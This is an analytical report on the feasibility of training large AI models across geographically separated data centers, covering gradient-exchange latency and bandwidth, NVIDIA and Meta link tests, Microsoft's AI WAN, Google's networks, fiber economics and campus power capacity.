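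Still, Patel and colleagues have a point about the long run. Extra bandwidth shortens only the sending time, so a company that keeps adding fiber will eventually be left with the distance delay, which matters if steps are short. The table below keeps Epoch AI's cluster, model and 4,800 km ring but changes the batch size. The last column shows the bandwidth needed for an exchange to take at most 5 percent of a step's duration.

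| Batch size | Step time | Exchange at 6 Pbps, as share of step | Bandwidth for 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens | 4.8 s | 4.5 percent | about 5 Pbps |
| 275 million tokens | 1.2 s | 18 percent | over 30 Pbps |
| 100 million tokens | 0.43 s | 50 percent | impossible at any bandwidth |

With a batch of 100 million tokens, the largest that Khona and colleagues tested, the distance delay alone takes up 5.6 percent of the step. Overlapping the exchange with computation could hide much of the delay, but Epoch AI's simple budget would no longer work. Latency becomes the limit if batches cannot keep growing as clusters do. If they can, then under the square-root rule and with a fixed 100-day run, the dataset would have to be 100 times larger before steps were so short that a 24-millisecond delay took up 5 percent of each one.

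The balance between sending time and distance delay also depends on the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token but has to exchange gradients for all of them. The model in Epoch AI's example has 18 times as many parameters in total as it uses per token. A conventional model with 4 trillion parameters, all used for every token, would need about the same computation per token, but its gradient would take only about 0.01 seconds to send at 6 Pbps, so the distance delay would be the larger part of the exchange.

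### NVIDIA's 1,000 km test

The formula describes an ideal link, so tests on physical links are useful. In 2025, NVIDIA reported training Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, in Oracle cloud data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago alone, then on 1,536 GPUs at each site, so only the split changed.

NVIDIA relied on two main techniques. The first is a three-step all-reduce. The GPUs at each site combine their gradients, the two sites exchange the combined results, and each site then distributes the final sum to its own GPUs. This keeps most of the traffic off the long link. The second is to split the exchange between the sites into chunks and send them while the GPUs are still computing.

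The split run reached over 96 percent of the single-site throughput. Its GPUs did useful work at 49 percent of their peak computing speed, compared with 51 percent at the single site. These measurements come from physical data centers, and NVIDIA mentions no simulated distance or GPUs.

The measured round trip between the sites was 21 milliseconds, about twice what the formula gives for 1,000 km. Fiber routes are longer than straight lines, and equipment adds delay, so the distance term is best treated as a minimum. If Epoch AI's ring had twice its calculated delay, each exchange would take 0.24 seconds, still just within 5 percent of a step.

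The test doesn't show how much bandwidth a split run needs, because NVIDIA published neither the link's capacity nor the length of a training step. At 16 bits per parameter, the formula gives 5.4 terabits per exchange, which would take about half a second at 10 Tbps and over 5 seconds at 1 Tbps. Either speed could be consistent with the 96 percent figure if the steps were long enough and the exchange overlapped enough with computation.

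A cluster of 3,072 GPUs is also a fairly easy case. Thirty times as many GPUs would process the same batch in about a thirtieth of the time, leaving much less time to exchange data while the GPUs compute. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the GPUs and, according to CRN's *Nvidia*, a technology trade press article, Spectrum-XGS, a networking product for linking distant data centers.

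### Meta's measurements of slower and longer links

Li and colleagues test this in more detail, measuring the effects of bandwidth and distance separately. Meta has run training jobs across several buildings on more than 100,000 GPUs since it pre-trained Llama 4. The links between these buildings have much less capacity than the networks inside them, and the GPUs could together send three to eight times as much data as the links can carry. The links are sufficient because only about 11 percent of the traffic goes between buildings. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings and keeps the other forms of parallelism inside them.

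To study longer distances, the researchers connected clusters of Nvidia H100 GPUs through spools of fiber up to 500 km long. The duration of nearly every exchange they timed grew linearly with distance, as the formula predicts. The exception was the largest all-reduce, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km.

They also simulated a job on 100,000 GPUs. With data parallelism between buildings, raising the link latency from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, roughly the difference between 10 km and 200 km of fiber, made each step only 7 percent longer. But when the simulated network also lost 0.02 percent of its data packets, the same increase made each step 30 percent longer. Each lost packet must be resent, and the sender detects the loss only after a delay that grows with distance. Li and colleagues report that packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as inside its buildings,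 so Epoch AI's allowance of one retry per exchange may be far too small.

Distance can also prevent a link from reaching its rated bandwidth. The sender must track data until the receiver confirms its arrival, and network cards can track only a limited amount. Li and colleagues give the example of an NVIDIA card that spreads packets over many routes and can track about 2 megabytes per connection. With a latency of 1,000 microseconds, that connection can carry at most 16 Gbps, however much capacity the fiber has. Engineers can open more connections, but those use up resources on the card and the switches.

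The distance delay can also occur more than once per step. The formula counts it once because it treats the whole gradient as a single, well-organized exchange. In one simulated setup, the training software ran 62 exchanges per step, each passing around a ring of 1,024 GPUs in many small pieces. At a latency of 1,000 microseconds, the delay took up most of the communication time. This result supports Patel and colleagues' concern about latency more than the formula does, but the repeated delay comes from how the software organizes the exchange, and techniques like NVIDIA's three-step all-reduce avoid much of it.

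For mixture-of-experts models, Li and colleagues found that data parallelism isn't always the best choice between sites. They trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, with links between the clusters that could carry only a sixteenth of what the GPUs could send. With 128 experts, pipeline parallelism between the clusters gave a 49 percent speedup over data parallelism. Pipeline traffic depends on the number of tokens, not parameters, so adding experts doesn't increase it. A company with limited bandwidth and a very large mixture-of-experts model might therefore do better to divide the layers between sites, which Epoch AI's plan avoids. However, lost packets slow pipeline parallelism more than data parallelism. In the simulation with 0.02 percent packet loss, the longer latency nearly doubled the length of each step.

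## What dedicated fiber have Microsoft and Google put in place?

Microsoft has built a fiber network reserved for AI work, called the AI WAN (wide area network), to connect distant sites. Since mid-2026, it has linked two very large working data centers, one in Wisconsin and one in Atlanta. Google connects its sites through Jupiter, a network that also carries storage traffic, and its 2026 announcements don't include the capacity of those connections. Microsoft has the best-documented plans for linking the campuses that OpenAI uses.

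### Microsoft's AI WAN

In September 2025, Microsoft introduced a data center design called Fairwater, with the first site in Wisconsin. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, the company was already building several identical sites elsewhere in the United States and wanted to link them. Two months later, Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* announced the first link, a direct connection between the Wisconsin site and a second Fairwater site that had begun operating in October 2025. The two sites are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire.

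Microsoft keeps ordinary cloud traffic off the AI WAN, which it compares to a carpool lane on a congested highway. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, said the network is separate because a slow connection anywhere holds up a synchronous run. Microsoft also adjusted the network's layout and routing software to make paths as direct as possible.

Microsoft put the network's capacity at 400 Tbps at its Build developer conference in 2025, but it did not repeat the figure in the November announcement or say there how much of the capacity serves the Wisconsin–Atlanta route.

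### What "120,000 miles" counts

Microsoft disclosed more about length. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the company delivered "over 120,000 new fiber miles across the US" in a year. A fiber mile is one mile of a single glass strand, so a mile of cable with 200 strands counts as 200 fiber miles. The figure covers the whole country, not only the route from Wisconsin to Atlanta.

Microsoft's 120,000 fiber miles would cover about 840 route miles if its cables had as many strands as those of Zayo, an American company that builds fiber routes and sells capacity on them. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports that Zayo has 32 million fiber miles along 224,000 route miles, an average of about 143 strands. The estimate of 840 miles is not much more than the distance between the two Fairwater sites. The true length is probably greater, because a company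 can buy a few strands in somebody else's cable. But Microsoft almost certainly did not add 120,000 route miles in a year, since Zayo's own construction projects covered a little over 15,000 route miles in 18 months.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* calls all 120,000 miles of the fiber new, but its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company built some of the network's cables and repurposed others it had acquired years earlier. It also says the 120,000 miles increased Microsoft's total fiber mileage by more than 25 percent in one year.

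The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if the AI WAN combines 120,000 added miles with some older cable, because strands that Microsoft already owned would not increase its total. "New" could also mean new to Microsoft, since buying strands in an old cable would add to its fiber miles.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted in October 2025 that the company had expanded its North American fiber by 40 percent, according to Blockchain.News' *Satya Nadella* (2025). That is compatible with Microsoft's 25 percent if the lower figure refers to its worldwide network. For example, adding 120,000 miles would expand a 300,000-mile North American network by 40 percent and a 450,000-mile worldwide network by about 27 percent.

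### How companies build a link this long

A single strand of fiber can carry many signals at once, each on a slightly different wavelength of light. At one end, devices called transponders turn electrical data into light, and a multiplexer combines the beams onto the strand. Equipment at the other end separates them. Links normally use strands in pairs, one for each direction.

Patel and colleagues describe a system with 152 wavelengths per fiber pair. At 800 Gbps per wavelength, one pair carries 121.6 Tbps, although operators more commonly aim for 20 to 60 Tbps. Part of this speed comes from encoding more bits in each signal. A common long-distance method uses 16 distinguishable wave shapes in each of two polarizations (directions in which the light wave vibrates). The 256 possible combinations encode 8 bits at a time, compared with 2 bits for the simpler transceivers inside data centers.

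The amplifiers, one every 60 to 100 km, boost all the wavelengths together without converting them to electrical signals. After every third amplifier, another device evens out differences between the wavelengths. On some routes of thousands of kilometers, operators also need stations that convert the signal to electrical form, clean it up and retransmit it.

These rules give 11 to 18 amplifier locations on a straight route between the Fairwater sites. Carrying 400 Tbps would take 500 wavelengths at 800 Gbps, which would fit on four fiber pairs in the 152-wavelength system, or eight pairs in the 64-wavelength system that Epoch AI assumed. Eight pairs over 700 miles is about 11,000 fiber miles, less than a tenth of what Microsoft added in one year. Microsoft could be using the rest on other routes, or keeping some of it dark (with no equipment sending light through it) for later.

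At Epoch AI's prices, digging a 1,130 km trench would cost about $60 million, while eight pairs of fiber would cost about $500,000. Companies therefore tend to lay many more strands than they need at first. Patel and colleagues write that operators often start with a few wavelengths per strand and add more as demand grows, which raises a cable's capacity without more digging. An owner of spare strands could upgrade a link quickly, but would still have to buy transponders for both ends.

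Links shorter than about 50 km are simpler. A company can lay thousands of fiber pairs and plug transceivers directly into the switches at each end. It can combine 64 transceivers of 400 Gbps on one pair, for about 25.5 Tbps, or give each transceiver its own pair, which wastes fiber but saves space in the data center. Google's sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs are close enough together to be connected this way.

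### What 400 Tbps would allow

Suppose that all 400 Tbps ran between Wisconsin and Atlanta. By the same formula as before, the distance delay for a full exchange between the sites would be:

2,260 km × 5 microseconds per km ≈ 0.011 seconds

The time to send the gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, would be:

32 terabits / 400 Tbps = 0.08 seconds

The exchange would take about 0.09 seconds in total. To keep it within Epoch AI's allowance of 5 percent of a training step, the step would have to last at least 1.8 seconds. The step could be shorter if the exchange overlapped with computation. Sending the data takes about seven times as long as the delay caused by distance, so Microsoft would gain more from extra capacity than from a straighter cable.

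Microsoft designed the network between Fairwater sites to support training much larger models, with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". The gradient of a model with 100 trillion parameters is 1.6 petabits, which would take 4 seconds to send at 400 Tbps. To keep that transfer within 5 percent of each training step, steps would have to last at least 80 seconds. To train such a model synchronously across both sites, Microsoft would need either far more capacity or a method that sends less than the full gradient at each step.

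The link would also have far less capacity than the networks at each end. Every GPU at a Fairwater site has an 800 Gbps connection to the others, so 500 GPUs could fill a 400 Tbps link. Microsoft says each site has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. If a site had 200,000, they could send 400 times as much data as the link could carry. For Meta's links between buildings, the ratio is three to eight times. Synchronous training could still work, because only the combined gradients need to cross the link, but Microsoft couldn't treat the two sites as one uniform cluster.

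All of this may overstate the capacity of the Wisconsin–Atlanta route. Nadella also wrote in his October 2025 post that a single AI WAN project had added capacity equal to one fifth of Microsoft's global network. Converge Digest, a networking trade publication, reported the capacity of Microsoft's wide area network as more than 2 Pbps that year, and a fifth of 2 Pbps is 400 Tbps. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that 400 Tbps was the total for a project with several routes. If the Wisconsin–Atlanta route had half of that, exchanging the gradient of the 2-trillion-parameter model would take about 0.17 seconds.

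### Has Microsoft trained a model over the link?

In its announcements of the link between the two Fairwater sites, Microsoft has named its Superintelligence Team, its Copilot products and OpenAI as the intended users. It has not named there any model that it or OpenAI trained across the two sites.

For the first months, Microsoft could not do a full-scale training run across both sites because it had not finished the Wisconsin data center. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported its completion on June 23, 2026. The Russian technology site ServerNews had already reported, in *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, that it was running hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, ahead of schedule, and was connected to the Georgia site. Microsoft had also connected Atlanta to its older AI supercomputers, so it could have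 used the network for smaller training runs earlier.

At Microsoft's Build conference on June 2, 2026, Nadella told developers that the AI WAN connected every Fairwater data center. According to the transcript in *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), he called the result a "truly fungible compute fabric", meaning that any job can run on any part of it. He did not mention a particular training run in that passage.

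Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft Azure, described the network's purpose as running "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware", with several sites supporting that job. *Infinite scale* puts more emphasis on flexibility. It lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic training data as separate kinds of work, which Microsoft can assign to different sites to keep all its GPUs busy.

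*Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, takes the flexible reading further. It says pre-training typically stays at one site because it is the most sensitive to delay, while reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation can run elsewhere. The article attributes none of this to a Microsoft engineer and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 helped produce parts of the text, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft does.

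The arithmetic partly supports that account. In reinforcement learning, a distant site mostly needs an updated copy of the model's parameters from time to time. Sending 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take the same 0.08 seconds at 400 Tbps, and a delay of a minute might do little harm. Pre-training across the two sites would require an exchange every few seconds for weeks. A network built for pre-training could therefore easily handle reinforcement learning, but if Microsoft uses its network for reinforcement learning, that wouldn't show the network can handle pre-training.

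Russinovich's comments suggest that Microsoft aims to pre-train models across regions. He told Microsoft's writers in November 2025 that companies need to be able to train across regions, and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. This implies that training across regions was still new to the industry, though it doesn't rule out that Microsoft had tried it. Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-1, the best-known recent model from its own AI group, on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 GPUs in a single cluster at one site, a job small enough to need no link between sites.

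### How Google divides the traffic

In April 2026, Google announced its TPU 8t training chip and Virgo, a new network that works inside a data center. According to Siman-Tov and Singh, traffic between sites goes over Jupiter, Google's existing network, which also connects the chips to storage and general-purpose computers.

| Connection | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack or pod | Nvidia's NVLink, up to 72 GPUs per rack | Google's own chip-to-chip links, up to 9,600 TPUs per superpod |
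| Within a site | Ethernet network, 800 Gbps per GPU | Virgo, up to 134,000 TPUs in one data center |
| Between sites | AI WAN, for AI work only | Jupiter, which also carries storage traffic |
| Capacity between sites | 400 Tbps quoted in 2025; routes covered unclear | Not given in the April 2026 announcements |

In a synchronous run across two sites, the TPUs in each pod would probably combine their gradients first, then the pods in each data center would combine theirs over Virgo. Each site would then send its total to the other over Jupiter. Google has not described the procedure in this detail for the new chips, but this sequence fits the way it trained Gemini Ultra, with the most frequent exchanges on the fastest connections.

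Keeping Virgo separate from Jupiter means that storage traffic, such as training data, doesn't compete with the exchanges between pods, and that Google can upgrade each network on its own schedule. Exchanges between sites still share Jupiter with other traffic. Google might reserve part of Jupiter's capacity for training, but Siman-Tov and Singh don't discuss this.

Virgo's capacity of up to 47 Pbps applies inside a single data center, not to long-distance links. It is the rate at which one half of a network of 134,000 TPUs can exchange data with the other half. Virgo also cuts network latency by 40 percent compared with Google's previous generation by removing layers of switches inside the data center. This doesn't shorten the 5 milliseconds that light needs to cross 1,000 km of fiber.

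Most of what is known about Google's cables between sites comes from outside analysts. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google was upgrading three sites in the region around its Council Bluffs campus with high-bandwidth fiber, but they did not give the links' capacity.

### What does the claim of a million TPUs demonstrate?

Google's advertised figure is more than a million connected TPU 8t chips. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, also promises "near-linear scaling for up to a million chips in a single logical cluster", meaning that doubling the number of chips almost doubles the speed of training. He credits Virgo and two pieces of Google software, the programming library JAX and Pathways, which coordinates work across large numbers of chips.

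The claim describes what Google designed the system to do. Neither Vahdat's article nor *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) reports a training run at that size or a measurement of scaling across sites. Google had not yet made the chips generally available but expected to later in the year. NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia was far smaller, at 3,072 GPUs, but NVIDIA published the test's speed with and without the split.

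The numbers also look more like design limits than test results. Vahdat and Lohmeyer give corresponding figures for a Virgo network of Nvidia GPUs, with up to 80,000 in one data center and up to 960,000, exactly 12 times as many, across sites. For TPUs, eight data centers with 134,000 chips each would have 1.07 million, which fits the phrase "more than one million". Google could have calculated both totals by multiplying the size of one network by the number of networks its software can coordinate.

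A million TPUs would be far more than Google is known to have used in one training run. Even the highest estimate for Gemini 2.5 is about 47 pods, or roughly 420,000 older and slower chips, and Epoch AI's own estimate was less than half of that. A "single logical cluster" also need not run a single job, because software can manage a million chips as one pool and still give each training run the chips at one site, as in the flexible reading of Microsoft's network.

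Patel and colleagues expected training across oceans to be much harder than training across land. Undersea cables often have only 8 to 12 fiber pairs, while companies lay hundreds or thousands of pairs at a time on some land routes. With 12 pairs at 40 Tbps each, an undersea cable would carry 480 Tbps, which training would have to share with other traffic.

### OpenAI's campuses

Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to connect several very large campuses and run huge training jobs across the country. Microsoft and OpenAI were also working with the cloud and data center companies Oracle, Crusoe, CoreWeave, QTS and Compass to get more computing power. The analysts expected the two companies to be the first with a multi-gigawatt computing system.

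Microsoft has since carried out part of that plan. Patel and colleagues singled out a Wisconsin campus that would be larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined, most likely the one where Microsoft put the first Fairwater data center. Microsoft used the AI WAN to link that data center to a site in another region and named OpenAI as a user. This confirms that the network exists, but not that the giant training jobs have run on it.

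OpenAI also has campuses outside Microsoft's cloud, through Stargate, its data center program with Oracle, SoftBank and others, and through projects of its own. One, Project Camellia, is planned for Effingham County, Georgia. The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Project Camellia" in Georgia secures a massive 3.2-gigawatt power deal* covers the campus's electricity, water use and payments to the community, and mentions no fiber link to other sites. OpenAI may well intend to link its campuses, since it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, but the public evidence for a linked Stargate network is based more on that precedent than on a stated plan.

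Using several providers would complicate such a link. Microsoft built the AI WAN for its own data centers, and its announcements do not describe connections to campuses that Oracle or CoreWeave operate. To use two providers' sites in one training run, OpenAI would need fiber between the sites and an agreement on who controls the network equipment at each end.

### Buying fiber from carriers

Large cloud companies prefer to build their own long-distance networks, dealing directly with equipment makers and construction firms, according to Patel and colleagues. They don't always have to dig, because they can buy or lease existing fiber and install their own transponders. Most American cities still have plenty of unused fiber, and companies that build roads, railways or power lines often lay cable alongside as a side business, because their crews are already on site.

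Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training* relays a claim that Microsoft signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. The article also mentions permits to dig between particular data centers, which would be good evidence of where the cables go but not of what Microsoft sends through them.

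The $10 billion figure seems too large for links among a few campuses. At Epoch AI's figure of about $60,000 per kilometer for a trench and a 120-pair cable, it would pay for nearly 170,000 km of new route. Even if Microsoft signed contracts of that size, much of the money might go to equipment, years of maintenance or capacity for ordinary cloud customers. Spending on fiber is therefore weak evidence for the headline's conclusion that a company has solved training across distant sites.

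Under a deal with Nvidia announced in August 2026, Zayo is building more than 8,000 miles of fiber, including six new long-distance routes and extra capacity in 10 busy markets. Nvidia gets significant access to capacity on the routes as a customer, but the network is not private. Zayo owns and operates the routes and can sell the remaining capacity to others.

Casper reports that Lumen is Zayo's closest rival in size, with about 350,000 route miles, and has also won large fiber contracts related to AI. She doesn't name Lumen's customers, and Nvidia is the only customer she names for Zayo's new routes. Carriers' sales show strong demand for long-distance capacity, but buyers could use it just as easily to serve AI models to the public or copy data between sites as to train a model across them.

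## How large are the linked sites, and why was training split among them?

The campuses that Google and Microsoft have linked, or could link, each supply between about 140 and 640 megawatts to their computing equipment. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, supplies about 820 megawatts. Google and Microsoft say they spread work over several sites because each site has limited power, and Google also cites limited space. Other companies have since built single campuses of more than a gigawatt, so a training run that needs a gigawatt no longer has to be split among sites.

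### Measuring a campus from outside

Companies seldom publish how much power a campus uses. Microsoft declined to give a figure for its Atlanta site and said only that the whole Fairwater network would use "multigigawatts", according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025). Most detailed figures therefore come from outsiders, especially from a database by Epoch AI. In late 2026 it covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an operator or chip owner and are less than about 10 km apart, so most of its entries are whole campuses.

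Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers find and measure them. They start from company announcements, news articles and permit files, then study satellite images. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an idea of the power:

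IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity for computing equipment alone. To include cooling and other overhead, Epoch AI multiplies it by about 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about the site.

At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit document, 144,480 gallons per minute, implies almost the same capacity. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at only 79 megawatts. Google seems to have installed far more cooling than the computers need, so estimating IT power from the towers alone would give much too high a figure.

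When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies the count by the power each chip needs, which is more reliable. It also compares sources. For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. It expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so a campus listed at 237 megawatts of IT power probably has between 170 and 330.

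The researchers once made a larger mistake, estimating 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Wisconsin site because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Their current estimate is 369 megawatts.

Generators are another clue to a site's power, because they burn diesel and normally need an air-quality permit that lists their number and size. This clue is becoming less dependable. Microsoft chose its Atlanta site for its reliable grid connection and decided not to install on-site generation for the GPUs, so an estimate based on the generators there would be too low.

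### Google's campuses in Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio

The table shows Epoch AI's latest estimates of IT power, which it published between July and November 2026.

| Campus | IT power | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Council Bluffs, Iowa (newer eastern part) | 237 MW | Land cleared for what look like two more buildings |
| Google, Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 395 MW in 2028 |
| Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW | Two more buildings under construction |
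| Google, Lincoln, Nebraska | 141 MW | 283 MW in 2027 |
| Google, New Albany, Ohio | 333 MW | Fifth building nearly complete |
| Google, Columbus, Ohio | 303 MW | 386 MW in 2027 |
| Google, Lancaster, Ohio | 137 MW | No expansion listed |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 636 MW | No expansion listed |
| OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | No expansion listed |

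The four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska have 852 megawatts in total. Three of them are about 24 km apart, and the fourth, Lincoln, is about 80 km away. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that the older, western part of Council Bluffs had close to 300 megawatts and Papillion more than 250. They expected the four campuses to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

That forecast was about right for total capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* leaves out the older western part. Including it would bring the group to roughly 1,150 megawatts, but much of it runs ordinary Google services, so the power available for training is probably lower.

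Patel and colleagues also expected Lincoln to become Google's largest single site. So far it is the smallest of the four, and its first building opened only in 2026. Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln* cites an application to the US Army Corps of Engineers that divides construction into seven phases, so the site may still catch up.

Campuses with equal power can have very different computing capacity. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak speed. The eastern part of Council Bluffs has about 339,000. Papillion has the same power but only 101,000, according to Epoch AI's *Google Papillion*, because its TPUs are older. In a synchronous run across all the chips at both, Papillion would process less than a third as much of each batch as eastern Council Bluffs.

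Patel and colleagues forecast that the three campuses in Google's Ohio group would total 1 gigawatt by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates in *Google New Albany*, *Google Columbus* and *Google Lancaster* add up to 686 megawatts at that date and 773 megawatts now.

The estimates may differ partly because analysts count different things. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* lists seven Google buildings in New Albany, while Epoch AI tracks five. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis later put the Ohio sites at more than 1 gigawatt in total, with about 500 megawatts for AI. That is well below Epoch AI's 773 megawatts, so the share of these buildings that Google uses for AI is uncertain.

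Based on the addresses Measured AI lists, the three Ohio campuses are roughly 30 to 45 km apart in a straight line. Google is also building a fourth campus nearby, on a much smaller plot of about 85 acres, and expects to finish it by mid-2027.

Measured AI goes further and says that New Albany and Columbus are the main training sites for current Gemini models, and that training can span Ohio, Iowa and Nebraska. It gives no source for either claim.

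### Fairwater and Abilene

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the Atlanta site at 321 megawatts in November 2025, when Microsoft announced the link, and at 636 megawatts since June 2026. QTS, a data center company, built the campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, and Microsoft is the tenant.

According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, the first building there opened in April 2026. The two sites are 1,130 km apart and now have a combined capacity of about 1,005 megawatts. Microsoft expects the Wisconsin site to grow much larger, and satellite images from May 2026 showed that the company had regraded the land for nine more buildings, replacing an earlier design. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 737 megawatts in early 2027 and 2,263 megawatts by mid-2028, based partly on how long similar buildings took. The expansion could take longer than projected, and Microsoft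 already paused the second phase of construction in January 2025.

OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle at its Abilene campus, which is part of its Stargate program. The first building opened in September 2025 with 103 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an Oracle executive told investors a year later that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts. The campus total of 824 megawatts assumes that the last two opened by November 2026, which Epoch AI inferred from the pace of earlier buildings.

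Abilene is roughly 1,400 to 1,600 km from either Fairwater site. No company has announced a link between Abilene and Fairwater, so this section uses Abilene as an example of how much OpenAI can do at one location.

### Why one site was not enough

Kurian of Google Cloud gave DCD two reasons for splitting Gemini Ultra's training among sites. Splitting the work protects against power trouble at one site, and it allows Google to use a larger cluster "because of space and power considerations".

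Splitting a run among sites makes it more resilient only if the training software can continue with fewer chips when a site fails. Suppose a run uses two equal sites for 100 days and each site loses power for one day, on different days. If the other site carries on alone each time, the run never stops completely and loses 1 percent of its computing power, the same as a single-site run with a one-day outage. If the other site has to wait, the run loses two whole days.

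Microsoft attributes the split mostly to power. According to a copy of a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, part of its strategy is to spread out its power needs because one location can provide only so much energy. Azure general manager Alistair Speirs told Microsoft's own writers that a network of sites could take on problems "in ways that you just could not do in a single facility".

Land appears to limit these sites less than power does. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta covers 85 acres and is the company's first two-story data center. Google's New Albany campus covers 447 acres, according to Measured AI. Yet in late 2025 they had nearly the same IT power, about 321 and 333 megawatts respectively. Google's campus also includes older buildings, and the company may be keeping some of the land for growth, but a company short of land can still pack chips more tightly.

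Epoch AI explained in 2025 why power at one site is hard to get. The main obstacles were these:

- **Queues for grid connections.** Requests for 200 megawatts or more took over 55 months to process.
- **Utilities' caution.** A utility has to spend heavily on power lines for a very large customer and could be left with the cost if demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt. Smaller loads in several regions are easier to pass on to someone else.
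- **Transmission lines.** The highest-capacity lines in the United States carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, and most lines carry much less.
- **Grid stability.** A 10-gigawatt load would use more power than some entire states, and its demand could change quickly.

The queue is long compared with construction. The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation, less than a third of the 55-month wait. Developers can shorten the wait by generating their own power at first, as xAI did at its Colossus site in Memphis, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power when it wrote.

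However, the queue doesn't explain the campuses in the table very well. Eight of the ten have more than 200 megawatts of IT power, so a company would still have had to make large requests for most sites. Splitting would avoid the longest queues only if each site were below 200 megawatts.

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Google's and Meta's campuses around Columbus, is an example of the risk to utilities. It built an $85 million substation for Intel, which had reserved up to 500 megawatts for a chip factory. Intel then delayed the factory, whose power service won't begin until 2031. AEP Ohio found another customer, Meta, which has a temporary contract for up to 250 megawatts through 2028.

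Contracts can also make it safer for a utility to serve one very large load. Under AEP Ohio's data center tariff, a customer pays for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The minimum for Meta's 250 megawatts is about 212 megawatts. Utilities elsewhere have also been willing to serve very large loads. For example, OpenAI secured 3.2 gigawatts for its planned Project Camellia campus in Georgia.

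Spare capacity at existing power plants is another reason to split training among sites. Epoch AI found that the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, which runs mainly at peak demand, produces only 2 percent of its possible output in a year and has about 800 megawatts to spare. It also cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they cut their power use for 22 hours a year. That spare capacity is scattered, so a company would have to build in many places to use a lot of it.

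Google may soon need a private power plant even for a single site. Valley News Today reported that the company had privately proposed a fourth data center in Nebraska that would rely on a privately built and owned power plant. State lawmakers would have to pass a bill before the plant could connect to the local grid.

### Do companies enlarge single campuses first?

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that splitting a 10-gigawatt run is feasible but that companies would avoid it for as long as they could. Using several sites adds connections that can fail, complicates the software, and requires permits and skilled workers in more than one place. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, and a new method that needed constant communication might work only on one campus.

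According to the article's forecast, companies would secure sites with as much power as possible and link them "only" when they had no other option. They would build single sites of up to roughly a gigawatt, but for more than roughly 10 gigawatts they would prefer to link sites ranging from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. The forecast doesn't cover the range between 1 and 10 gigawatts, although the article's summary says that sites would probably reach several gigawatts before companies split training.

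Construction since then supports the first half of the forecast. Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), has 1,246 megawatts of IT power by Epoch AI's latest count. A site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037. Each has more than the two Fairwater sites combined. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects five sites of more than 1,500 megawatts by 2028, including Fairwater Wisconsin, an OpenAI site in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana.

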